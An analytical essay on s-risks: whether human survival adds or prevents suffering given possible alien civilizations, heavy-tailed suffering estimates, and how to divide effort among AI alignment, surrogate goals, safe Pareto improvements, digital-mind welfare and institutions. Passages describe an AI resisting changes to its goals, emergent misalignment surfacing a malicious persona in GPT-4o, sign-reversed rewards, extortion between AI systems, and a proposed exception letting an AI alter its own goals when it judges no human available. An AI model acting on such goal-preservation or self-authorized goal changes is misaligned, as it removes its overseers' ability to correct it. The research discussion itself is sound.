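Brauner and Grosse-Holz ask what would happen to the rest of the universe if humans went extinct. Aliens might settle it, or another intelligent species might evolve on Earth in the hundreds of millions of years the planet has left. If humans went extinct because they lost control of an AI, the AI would probably settle space itself. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect such settlers to be worse than humans by our standards, because what we would value after careful reflection probably depends partly on human biology and culture.

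In their example, Ana thinks human settlement of space would be bad on balance, and Chris thinks it would be good. If another civilization would settle space in humanity's place, Ana should become less pessimistic about human survival, because extinction would no longer leave the universe empty and might lead to something worse. Chris could become more or less optimistic about human survival, depending on whether the replacement would be bad or merely less good.

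Suppose Ana expects human settlement to create 40 units of good and 60 of bad, a net −20. She also thinks that after extinction there is an even chance of a replacement civilization that creates the same total of good and bad, but with half the ratio of good to bad. That means 25 units of good and 75 of bad, a net −50, so extinction is worth −25 on average. Given that chance, Ana should slightly prefer survival.

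Ana might still think survival is worse than extinction, because Brauner and Grosse-Holz grant that aliens may care about things that are neither good nor bad to us. If the replacement civilization creates only a fifth as much good and bad, extinction is worth −5, and survival is worse by 15 units instead of 20.

The argument is weaker for someone who counts only suffering. In the version where Ana changes her mind, survival leads to 60 units of suffering and extinction to 37.5 on average. Survival still adds suffering, and she changes her mind only because she also counts the good.

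It is also unclear whether the replacement would be worse. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* collects arguments on both sides without endorsing them. Humans are unusually compassionate among Earth's animals, but they are likely to be biased in their own favor. A human civilization might even cause more suffering than others because humans are sentient and conflicts may target their values.

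### A heavy tail that nearly cancels

Suppose a civilization will certainly fill our part of the universe. If humans survive, that civilization will be human, with a 1 percent chance of turning out terrible and containing 10,000 units of suffering. If it doesn't turn out terrible, it will contain 1 unit. If humans die out, aliens will fill the same space, and their civilization will have a 0.9 percent chance of turning out terrible. The two outcomes are independent.

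| Human civilization | Alien replacement | Probability | Difference humanity makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrible | Mild | 0.99% | +9,999 |
| Mild | Terrible | 0.89% | −9,999 |
| Both terrible | Both terrible | 0.01% | 0 |
| Both mild | Both mild | 98.1% | 0 |

If humans survive, expected suffering is 101 units, and the worst 1 percent of futures account for 99 percent of it, which is extreme tail dominance. But expected suffering without humans would be 91 units, so humanity's survival adds only 10.

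Baumann's tail share is not a useful measure of this difference. The cases in which humanity makes things much worse add 99 units and the cases in which it makes things much better subtract 89, so the worse cases alone contribute about ten times the net figure.

The two tails of impact exist here only because each civilization's chance of becoming terrible is independent of the other's. If the same cause made both terrible, for example because all efficient computation involved suffering, humanity would rarely make any difference in the worst futures, but total suffering would have the same heavy tail.

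### How common other civilizations are

The argument holds only if other civilizations exist, or will exist, close enough to settle space that humans could reach. Recent estimates on this point range from one extreme to the other.

The model by Sandberg and colleagues gave a 38 percent chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe. Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, rebuilt the model and got 26 percent, then 2.4 percent after treating humanity's existence as evidence. They reject every model that predicts an average of fewer than 0.05 civilizations in the observable universe, because such a model gives less than a 5 percent chance that even one appears. Many researchers object that our existence can't count as evidence in this way, because nobody could observe a universe without observers.

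Even the 2.4 percent figure supports the argument less than it seems to. Baak and Snoek count humanity as alone only when the predicted average is below one civilization, but at an average of exactly one, they put the chance that others exist at 42 percent. They also count any civilization that sends out detectable signals, wherever it is. The region humans could ever affect has about 4.5 percent of the observable universe's volume, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, though civilizations outside that region could expand into it.

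Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, try to explain why humanity seems to have appeared early. If intelligent life requires several very unlikely steps, most of it should arise long after today, on planets that stay habitable far longer than Earth. They propose that fast-expanding civilizations set a deadline by filling the universe and stopping later ones from arising. They estimate that such civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume and could meet humanity in 200 million to 2 billion years. In their model, astronomers don't see these civilizations because they travel almost as fast as their light and so arrive soon after it does.

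The Center on Long-Term Risk rebuilt this model and could not reproduce the result. Its estimate of the chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe depends on which theory we use to reason from our own existence. If we favor hypotheses on which more observers like us exist, the chance is below 0.1 percent. If we instead reason as if we were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist in civilizations like ours, it is about 85 percent, or between 64 and 92 percent under other starting assumptions. The second result would reverse if we were certain that planets around small, long-lived stars can support advanced life, which astronomers might find out.

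The lack of a visible frontier is also weaker evidence that nobody is expanding if expanding civilizations leave little trace. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) points out that Hanson and colleagues assume such civilizations visibly change the space they occupy.

Other civilizations could also exist without being replacements for humanity. Corbet (2025, *A Less Terrifying Universe*) favors a Galaxy with a modest number of civilizations, none of which has the technology or the desire for vast engineering projects. If the obstacle is technological, it would probably stop humans too, and the largest s-risks would be much less likely for every civilization.

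### How much of humanity's space others would take

Vinding quotes an estimate, based on the theory that favors more observers, that other civilizations will already hold 95 percent of the reachable universe when humans arrive. Without humans, those civilizations would eventually take about 70 percent of the rest. On those figures, human expansion adds only about 1.5 percent to the space that civilizations settle.

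Humanity therefore makes almost no difference to the total, but its survival can still raise or lower it slightly. If all civilizations cause equal suffering per galaxy, 30 percent of the suffering in human territory would not have happened without humans. Survival reduces suffering only if the others cause more than 1.4 times as much per galaxy as humans do. *Other Civilizations Would Claim 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* gives a best guess that others would take 84 percent of that territory, which lowers the threshold to 1.2 times, and a conservative figure of 64 percent, which raises it to 1.6 times.

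Those two percentages rest on a contested view about decisions. In a large enough universe, exact copies of a person face the same choice, and some theorists think the person should choose as if deciding for all of them. More copies exist if civilizations are common, so this view gives extra weight to possibilities with many civilizations. For people who count only what their own choice directly causes, *Other Civilizations Would Claim 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* finds that the claim that others would take most of the space is mostly wrong. If others would take only 10 percent of it, they would have to be ten times as bad as humans to cause as much suffering.

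### Relieving suffering that already exists

Humanity could also prevent suffering without displacing anyone, if the universe already contains beings that need help. Brauner and Grosse-Holz make what they call a wild guess at the size of this effect. They give a 20 percent chance that we would come to see the universe as full of beings or things that matter morally, in which case future altruists would spend a quarter of their resources on relieving what is bad. They also assume that future agents spend 40 times as much on aims like ours as on opposed ones. On these assumptions, altruists spend about 5 percent of their resources on relief in expectation, while other agents spend an amount equal to 2.5 percent of those resources on deliberately creating new suffering.

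On this estimate, humanity prevents twice as much suffering as it causes. But the two amounts would be equal if the ratio were 20 to 1 instead of 40 to 1, and nobody can estimate such a ratio that precisely. The calculation also leaves out by-product suffering, such as that of digital workers, which could easily exceed the 2.5 percent. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call the benefit an upper bound, because there may not be enough existing suffering for all of the effort to relieve.

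### Quality or survival

Vinding tentatively concludes that it is safest to work mostly on improving the quality of the future. Lowering the risk of human extinction might prevent alien s-risks, but it probably makes human ones more likely. Better values and more cooperation among humans reduce the suffering human civilization would cause and make it more likely that humans would be an improvement on whoever else might settle the same space.

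The earlier example supports him if the aliens' chance of turning out terrible is changed to 1.5 percent, which makes them worse than humans. Raising the chance of human survival by one percentage point then removes 0.5 units of expected suffering if aliens would otherwise take over, and adds 1 unit if nobody would. Someone who minimizes suffering should want that increase only if the chance that humanity is alone is below about a third. Published estimates of that chance run from under 0.1 percent to more than 90 percent. By contrast, cutting the human civilization's chance of turning out terrible from 1 percent to 0.9 percent removes 10 units in either case, provided humans survive.

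However, improving values without also reducing conflict could backfire, because a civilization that cares more about suffering is a better target for threats to cause it.

If humanity is alone in the universe, it is less likely to prevent suffering on a vast scale. Vinding thinks it still could, but in more speculative ways, such as cooperating with beings in parts of the universe that humans can never contact. He adds that humanity may not always be alone, since a later species from Earth could replace humans even in an otherwise empty universe.

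For people who count only suffering, work on quality is as useful as before, because it still removes 10 units. Their view of survival changes, because survival now clearly adds suffering. That is no good reason to hasten extinction, because Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's objection to the realistic means of doing so applies here too.

For people who also value happy lives, the conclusion is much less secure. If other civilizations were as good as ours and would take 84 percent of humanity's space, human survival would preserve only 16 percent of the value of that space. If nobody would take it, survival would preserve all of it, about six times as much. They would then need another reason to put the quality of the future ahead of survival. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* offers one that doesn't depend on other civilizations, which is that values, institutions and the division of resources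 might become fixed this century and shape civilization indefinitely.

The possibility that humanity is alone also deserves more weight than its probability suggests, because what humans do matters more if no aliens would take over. In *Ranking Explanations of the Fermi Paradox*, a Reducing Suffering essay on why we see no aliens, Tomasik makes a similar point about the hypothesis that intelligent life almost never evolves. In the original example, where aliens are slightly better than humans, raising humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.1 units of suffering if aliens would take over and 1 unit if humanity is alone. Even if the chance of being alone is 10 percent, that possibility accounts for slightly more than half of the expected effect.

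## Choosing AI work when the tail is heavy

How much suffering a future civilization causes may depend heavily on the goals of the first very capable AI systems. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that an AI can pursue a goal on a far larger scale than a person can, because software is easy to copy. An AI also has a strong reason to stop anyone from changing its goals, since it would judge the change by its current goals. If one system outcompeted its rivals, its goals could last for a very long time, and people alive now may be able to influence them.

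People who think the worst futures hold most expected suffering can still choose very different kinds of AI work. They can work on alignment in general, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend, or on preventing specific worst cases, such as threats between AI systems. They can also try to protect AI systems that might themselves suffer, or to improve the norms and institutions that shape how people use AI. Their view seems to favor work against specific worst cases, but the best choice also depends on how much each kind of work can achieve.

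### From the worst case to the median

The Center, following an argument by Lukas Gloor, claims that improving a worst-case future to the median prevents many times more suffering than eliminating all suffering from the median future. If the median future contains 1 unit of suffering and a worst-case future contains 1,000, the first change prevents 999 units. The second prevents 1 unit, the most that any improvement to the median future could prevent.

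The Center infers such a large gap from how little suffering the observable universe seems to contain compared with what is possible. But nobody has seen a civilization that has settled space and filled it with minds. The gap is much smaller if the median future includes a vast civilization with many mistreated workers.

The figures 999 and 1 measure how much is at stake in each future, not how likely each future is or how easily anyone can change it.

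### Two projects compared

Suppose by-product harm, such as the suffering of neglected digital workers, has a 20 percent chance of occurring and a size of 1 unit, while deliberate harm has a 0.1 percent chance and a size of 1,000 units. By-product harm then adds 0.2 units to expected suffering and deliberate harm adds 1 unit, so deliberate harm accounts for 83 percent of the total. The worst 1 percent of futures account for 84 percent and the worst 5 percent for 87 percent, which passes both of Baumann's tests for tail dominance.

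A project that cuts by-product harm by 10 percent removes 0.02 units, while one that cuts deliberate harm by 1 percent removes 0.01 units. The first project does twice as much good, although it works on the smaller problem.

Deliberate harm contributes five times as much expected suffering as by-product harm, so for the same cost, work on by-product harm is better if it removes more than five times as large a fraction of its target. If the probability of deliberate harm were one in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, deliberate harm would contribute half as much expected suffering as by-product harm. Work on deliberate harm would then have to remove more than twice as large a fraction of its target to be better.

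### General alignment

Successful alignment would make it less likely that an indifferent AI runs huge numbers of suffering minds or starts destructive conflicts. It would also give people time to think about how to settle space without causing suffering by accident.

But the Center lists several ways more alignment could make things worse. People with ordinary human values may be keen to spread life through space without ensuring that it goes well. A cruel ruler could use an obedient AI. Partial success could also lead to a near miss, in which an AI represents human values well enough to pursue their reverse.

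In the example, suppose an advance in alignment lowers the probability of by-product harm from 20 to 18 percent, which removes 0.02 units. If the same advance raises the probability of deliberate harm from 0.1 to 0.102 percent, it adds 0.02 units and the two effects cancel. Nobody can estimate a change in probability of one in 50,000, so it is unclear whether general alignment work reduces expected suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks such work is unlikely to be robustly positive for reducing s-risks. Its *2025 Plans* list the wider question of when and how any intervention robustly reduces s-risks as a research topic.

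Preventing the worst outcomes may also not require full alignment. Rough control over an AI's preferences might be enough to keep it from wanting revenge or starting conflicts. Someone who expects alignment to fail could still work on making the failure less harmful.

### Keeping an AI's goals far from their reversal

One response to near misses is to design AI systems so that no small error could make them seek the worst outcomes. Yudkowsky's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017) calls an outcome hyperexistential if it is worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paper clips. An AI that contains an exact description of human values is close to such an outcome, because changing one sign would make it seek the opposite of what people want. The description also identifies the most effective threat anyone could make against the AI.

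Yudkowsky first considers adding a decoy to the AI's goals. The designers would tell the AI that the worst possible outcome is for a sheet of paper to carry a particular meaningless string of characters. If an error reversed the AI's goals, the AI would cover the universe with these sheets, which is no worse than covering it with paper clips.

He thinks this would fail, because the AI would notice that nobody would make the sheets if its own goals did not mention them. Its easiest way to prevent the sheets would be to leave the decoy out of its successor's goals, which would remove the protection. The designers could instead choose a harmless event that sometimes happens anyway, so that deleting the decoy would not prevent it. They would have to weight it carefully, or the AI might neglect everything else to prevent it.

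Yudkowsky prefers to leave the dangerous information out of early systems. Designers would build an AI for limited tasks and have it avoid any large effect that its operators had not approved. If people labeled examples for it, they would give the same label, "bad", to outcomes in which everyone dies and to worse outcomes. Reversing such an AI's goals could still be disastrous, but the goals would not single out anything worse than extinction. By contrast, when the OpenAI model's reward was reversed, human raters had already singled out the worst texts.

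Yudkowsky argues that designers can't easily keep an AI far from causing extinction, because any AI powerful enough to save the world is also powerful enough to destroy it. Outcomes worse than extinction are a much narrower target, so designers can keep an AI much farther from causing them.

His advice is harder to follow with language models, because training on human writing teaches them a great deal about what people fear. The experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that GPT-4o already represented a malicious character before it was trained on bad examples. But a model can know about a terrible outcome without having it as a goal, and developers may be able to influence whether training brings out the malicious character.

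The Center on Long-Term Risk lists several studies of this from 2025 and 2026. In inoculation prompting, trainers give each training example an extra instruction that asks for the unwanted trait. The instruction already accounts for the trait, so training pushes the model less toward showing it in general. In one test, all the training answers were in Spanish and capital letters, and the added instruction told the model that it always speaks Spanish. When the researchers removed the instruction, the model still used capitals but answered in English.

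The method also reduced emergent misalignment, but prompts similar to the added instruction can still bring out the unwanted trait. A 2026 version that mixes in some safe examples with varied, ordinary prompts reduced this problem to the level of a model trained on clean data. These studies concern bad behavior in current models and don't show that an advanced AI's goals would be safe from reversal.

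### Surrogate goals

Yudkowsky's decoy would also make extortion less harmful, because anyone extorting the AI would threaten to produce the worthless sheets of paper instead of something terrible. Other researchers arrived at a similar idea independently. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann introduced the term "surrogate goals" in 2017.

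A surrogate goal works as follows:

1. Before anyone makes a threat, the owner gives the AI an extra goal, such as preventing other people from burning their own money. The owner does not care about this.
2. The AI takes a threat to burn money as seriously as a threat of real harm that would cost the threatener the same amount, and is equally likely to give in.
3. A threatener who knows this can threaten to burn money and expect the same concessions.
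4. If the AI refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the money burns and the owner loses nothing.

In the earlier threat example, the target loses 10 units by paying. If the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 50 and the threatener loses 2. If the target refuses a fifth of the time and the threatener always follows through, the target loses 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 18 units on average, and the threatener gains 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6. With a surrogate goal, the threatener still gains 7.6 units but the target loses only 8. If the original threat was to create suffering minds, no one creates them.

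The threatener loses nothing, so it has no reason to oppose the arrangement, whereas it would have reason to oppose a vow by the target never to give in. The owner also doesn't have to estimate how likely threats are, as it would before offering a fixed payment to be left alone.

But if the AI responds identically to both kinds of threat, the threatener has no reason to prefer the harmless one. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) addresses this by making the AI care slightly more about the surrogate goal than about the real one. It could, for example, treat a surrogate threat that takes 2 units of resources to carry out like an ordinary threat that takes 3. The threatener then does better by choosing the harmless threat, even if it somewhat doubts that the AI has the surrogate goal.

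The timing of the surrogate goal may also matter. If an owner decides how stubborn the AI will be and adds the surrogate goal afterward, threateners may suspect that the owner chose a tougher policy because refusing would no longer be dangerous. An AI that already has the surrogate goal when it sets its policy would lose something by refusing.

### Testing surrogate goals in language models

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) reports the first experiments on giving language models surrogate goals. Each of its 101 scenarios pairs an ordinary threat with a matching threat to burn money. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumors about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory, and in the matching version it threatens to burn its own money instead. The model should give in to the second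 threat as often as it originally gave in to the first.

They tried four methods:

- A single prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trained the model to answer threats to burn money as it would answer ordinary threats.
- A three-step procedure used separate conversations. In the first, the model decided whether the text contained a surrogate threat. In the second, it rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one. In the third, it responded to the rewritten text without seeing the original.
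- A variant of the three-step procedure used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

Fine-tuning came closest to the original behavior, the three-step procedure was a close second, and the single prompt did much worse. Oesterheld and colleagues then tested for side effects with 1,216 scenarios in which money was burning for reasons unrelated to threats and the model could stop it. Fine-tuning shifted the models' choices by roughly 9 percentage points on average, and the three-step procedure shifted them by 1 to 5 points. The three-step procedure had little or no effect on general ability, while the single prompt made Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, refuse more questions and score much worse. Oesterheld and colleagues favor the three-step procedure overall.

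The result is encouraging for a method that needs no access to a model's internal workings, but the models are old. The team did its fine-tuning in April 2024 on GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite so many threats that its three-step results covered only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The researchers also had to adjust the instructions to get a meaningful test. Some models never gave in to any threat, while others often gave in to pointless ones as readily as to real ones. (One pointless threat was to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.)

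The models could only give in or refuse. Real targets can also call the police or run advertisements to counter a smear campaign, and it is unclear what the equivalent response to a threat to burn money would be. More importantly, a surrogate goal protects the target only if the threatener notices it, believes it is real and changes its threat. The experiments tested only the targets, so they don't show that a threatener would do this.

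### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to the way agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies. The method is to make failed bargaining less harmful while bargaining as if it were just as harmful as before.

DiGiovanni gives an example in which two AI systems negotiate over a successor's values. One demands a 50 percent share. The other demands 80 percent and has committed to setting off a doomsday device if refused. The demands total more than 100 percent, so the device goes off unless something changes.

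Each system can add a clause to its strategy under which it will fight for control without the doomsday device if the two fail to agree and the other has a similar clause. Their demands stay at 50 and 80 percent, so neither gains bargaining power, and they don't need to agree on what division is fair. An ordinary struggle is bad, but better for both than doomsday. They could also agree to accept the result of a simulated war, although a very detailed simulation might contain minds that suffer.

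A party may decline an improvement that would benefit everybody. An AI that knows failure will do it little harm may demand more, as an insured driver may take more risks. Refusing to take part could also signal toughness. The parties might agree that some improvement is needed but insist on different ones, which recreates the original bargaining problem.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study agents that choose programs able to respond to each other's programs. They find conditions under which every agent prefers to take part in the same improvement, and none ends up worse off than if it had given the others everything they demanded. DiGiovanni's agenda lists the assumptions that still need work, which are that the agents commit independently, that they don't expect those who stay out to punish those who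 join, and that they can verify how each program would have responded to different ones.

An agent can remove the temptation to demand more by making the same demands it would have made if the other side had not taken part. Researchers have not settled whether that is enough. Some think the agent's demands should also match those it would have made if it had known that the other side would refuse.

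DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that early decisions could prevent this. For example, a company might forbid its AI from changing its own goals without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed all the humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when no human is available. This exception seems easy to add, but it would also let an AI decide for itself that no human is available.

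In 2026 the Center planned to test whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out such agreements. Its researchers had found the models mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, though useful for some tasks. The Center plans to continue this work in 2027.

A small increase in the chance that AI systems adopt a safe Pareto improvement could be valuable. Suppose threats cause 40 percent of the deliberate harm in the example, or 0.4 units, all in the 20 percent of cases where the systems fail to adopt one. Raising the adoption rate from 80 to 81 percent would remove a twentieth of the harm from threats, or 0.02 units, as much as cutting by-product harm by a tenth. If threats cause only 4 percent of deliberate harm, the gain is 0.002 units. Baumann considers large-scale threats very unlikely to materialize, so he might find the 4 percent figure more plausible.

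### Protecting AI systems that might suffer

Welfare protections for AI systems are mostly meant to prevent by-product harm. They could include designs that avoid suffering and rules about how owners may treat systems that might be able to suffer.

The effect of the rules depends on how much it costs to avoid suffering. If digital workers that don't suffer are easy to design, owners will probably use them anyway. If they are very expensive, owners will resist or evade the rules. Suppose owners would pay up to 1 percent more for such workers without rules, and up to 10 percent more with them. The rules then make a difference only if the extra cost is between 1 and 10 percent. If the extra cost falls in that range in 15 percent of the futures that would otherwise contain by-product harm, the rules remove 0.03 units of expected suffering, as much as cutting deliberate harm by 3 percent.

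Most cruelty laws exempt farm animals, which is a discouraging precedent. Rules for digital minds may have a better chance if governments adopt them before a large industry depends on practices the rules would ban.

More concern for digital minds could also backfire. The Center warns that people who value such minds may create many more of them, some of whom would be miserable. An AI trained to care about a wider range of beings would also do more damage if an error reversed its goals. Laws and design standards that people enforce from outside the AI avoid that risk, because they don't require the AI to have a detailed picture of what makes digital minds suffer.

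### Norms and institutions

Broad work tries to change conditions that many possible disasters share. The Center observes that an s-risk can happen only if the agents who hold most of the power are not motivated enough to prevent it, so a strong norm against risking vast suffering would help prevent every kind of s-risk. Less political polarization and more compromise could let a minority that cares about powerless beings win protections for them. International cooperation could slow technological races, and stable democracies could keep cruel people from taking power.

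Such work has drawbacks. If one group lobbies for space settlement and another lobbies against it, their efforts may cancel out, and both would do better to seek a compromise. Many people already work to reduce polarization for other reasons, so one more person may add little.

In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks*, Vinding argues against inferring from a heavy tail that people should concentrate on a few scenarios. In his figures for the United States in 2019, the top 1 percent of earners had about 6 percent of all income, the top 7 percent had a quarter, and the top 20 percent had half. (Estimates based on tax records often put the share of the top 1 percent two or three times as high.) If future suffering had this distribution, people could reasonably ignore the mildest scenarios but would still have a wide range to work on.

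Even in a much more concentrated distribution, there can be many large sources of suffering. If 135 sources accounted for half of all suffering, as 135 words account for half of the word occurrences in the Brown Corpus, completely eliminating an average one of them would reduce the total by 0.37 percent. A broad effort that reduced all suffering by 0.5 percent would do more.

The corpus also gives some support to a narrow focus. The word "the" accounts for about 7 percent of the text, 19 times the average for those 135 words. If forecasters could identify a source of suffering as dominant as "the", preventing it would be an excellent project. Vinding doubts that they can, and warns that people tend to settle on the hypothesis they find most plausible and underweight the others. He favors building a movement of people concerned about suffering, which could work on many sources and help discover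 which are the worst.

### How to divide the effort

In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, Baumann recommends putting a substantial part of the money and effort into worst cases and the rest into less extreme futures. He gives the ease of changing a future as much weight as the amount of suffering in it. He also credits Vinding with the point that a person can accept tail dominance and still prefer strategies that work in many futures, because arguments for preventing one specific disaster leave out the ones nobody has thought of.

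Baumann doesn't say how large the fraction should be, but the example with two harms can suggest figures. If each extra dollar did as much good as the one before, the whole budget should go to whichever kind of work is better. In practice, the best opportunities are usually funded first, so later dollars do less good. If removing twice as much harm takes four times the money, the best way to divide the budget depends on how much easier it is to reduce by-product harm than deliberate harm.

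| Fraction of by-product harm removed, compared with the fraction of deliberate harm removed for the same money | Best share of the budget for deliberate harm |
|---|---|
| The same | 96% |
| 2 times as large | 86% |
| 5 times as large | 50% |
| 10 times as large | 20% |
| 20 times as large | 6% |

These figures assume that deliberate harm has a probability of one in 1,000. If the probability is one in 10,000, the 50 percent in the middle row falls to 1 percent. Someone who considers the two probabilities equally likely should put 23 percent of the budget into work on deliberate harm. So a moderate division like Baumann's makes sense for people who are unsure about the probability and expect diminishing returns.

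Better evidence could justify dividing the money less evenly. If experiments showed that AI systems making threats accept surrogate goals and switch to harmless threats, work on deliberate harm would deserve more. Taylor proposes tracking the properties of AI systems that make them more likely to take part in catastrophic conflict, and such measurements could move the estimate in either direction. If developers were going to adopt the remedies anyway, the money would do more good elsewhere. In *AMA*, an online question session, Baumann (2020) named two likely reasons, apart from moral disagreements, why work on s-risks might not be worthwhile. The risks could be too improbable, or too far in the future for anyone to influence now, though he believed neither.

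Baumann's advice is about how to divide all the resources devoted to reducing future suffering, so one person does not have to divide their own the same way. The Center says that work on conflict between AI systems receives much less attention than alignment, and the Center on Long-Term Risk was trying to raise $400,000 to meet its target budget for 2026. A donor who thinks that a fifth of all resources should go to work on worst cases, and that far less does, should give only to that work until it receives a fifth.
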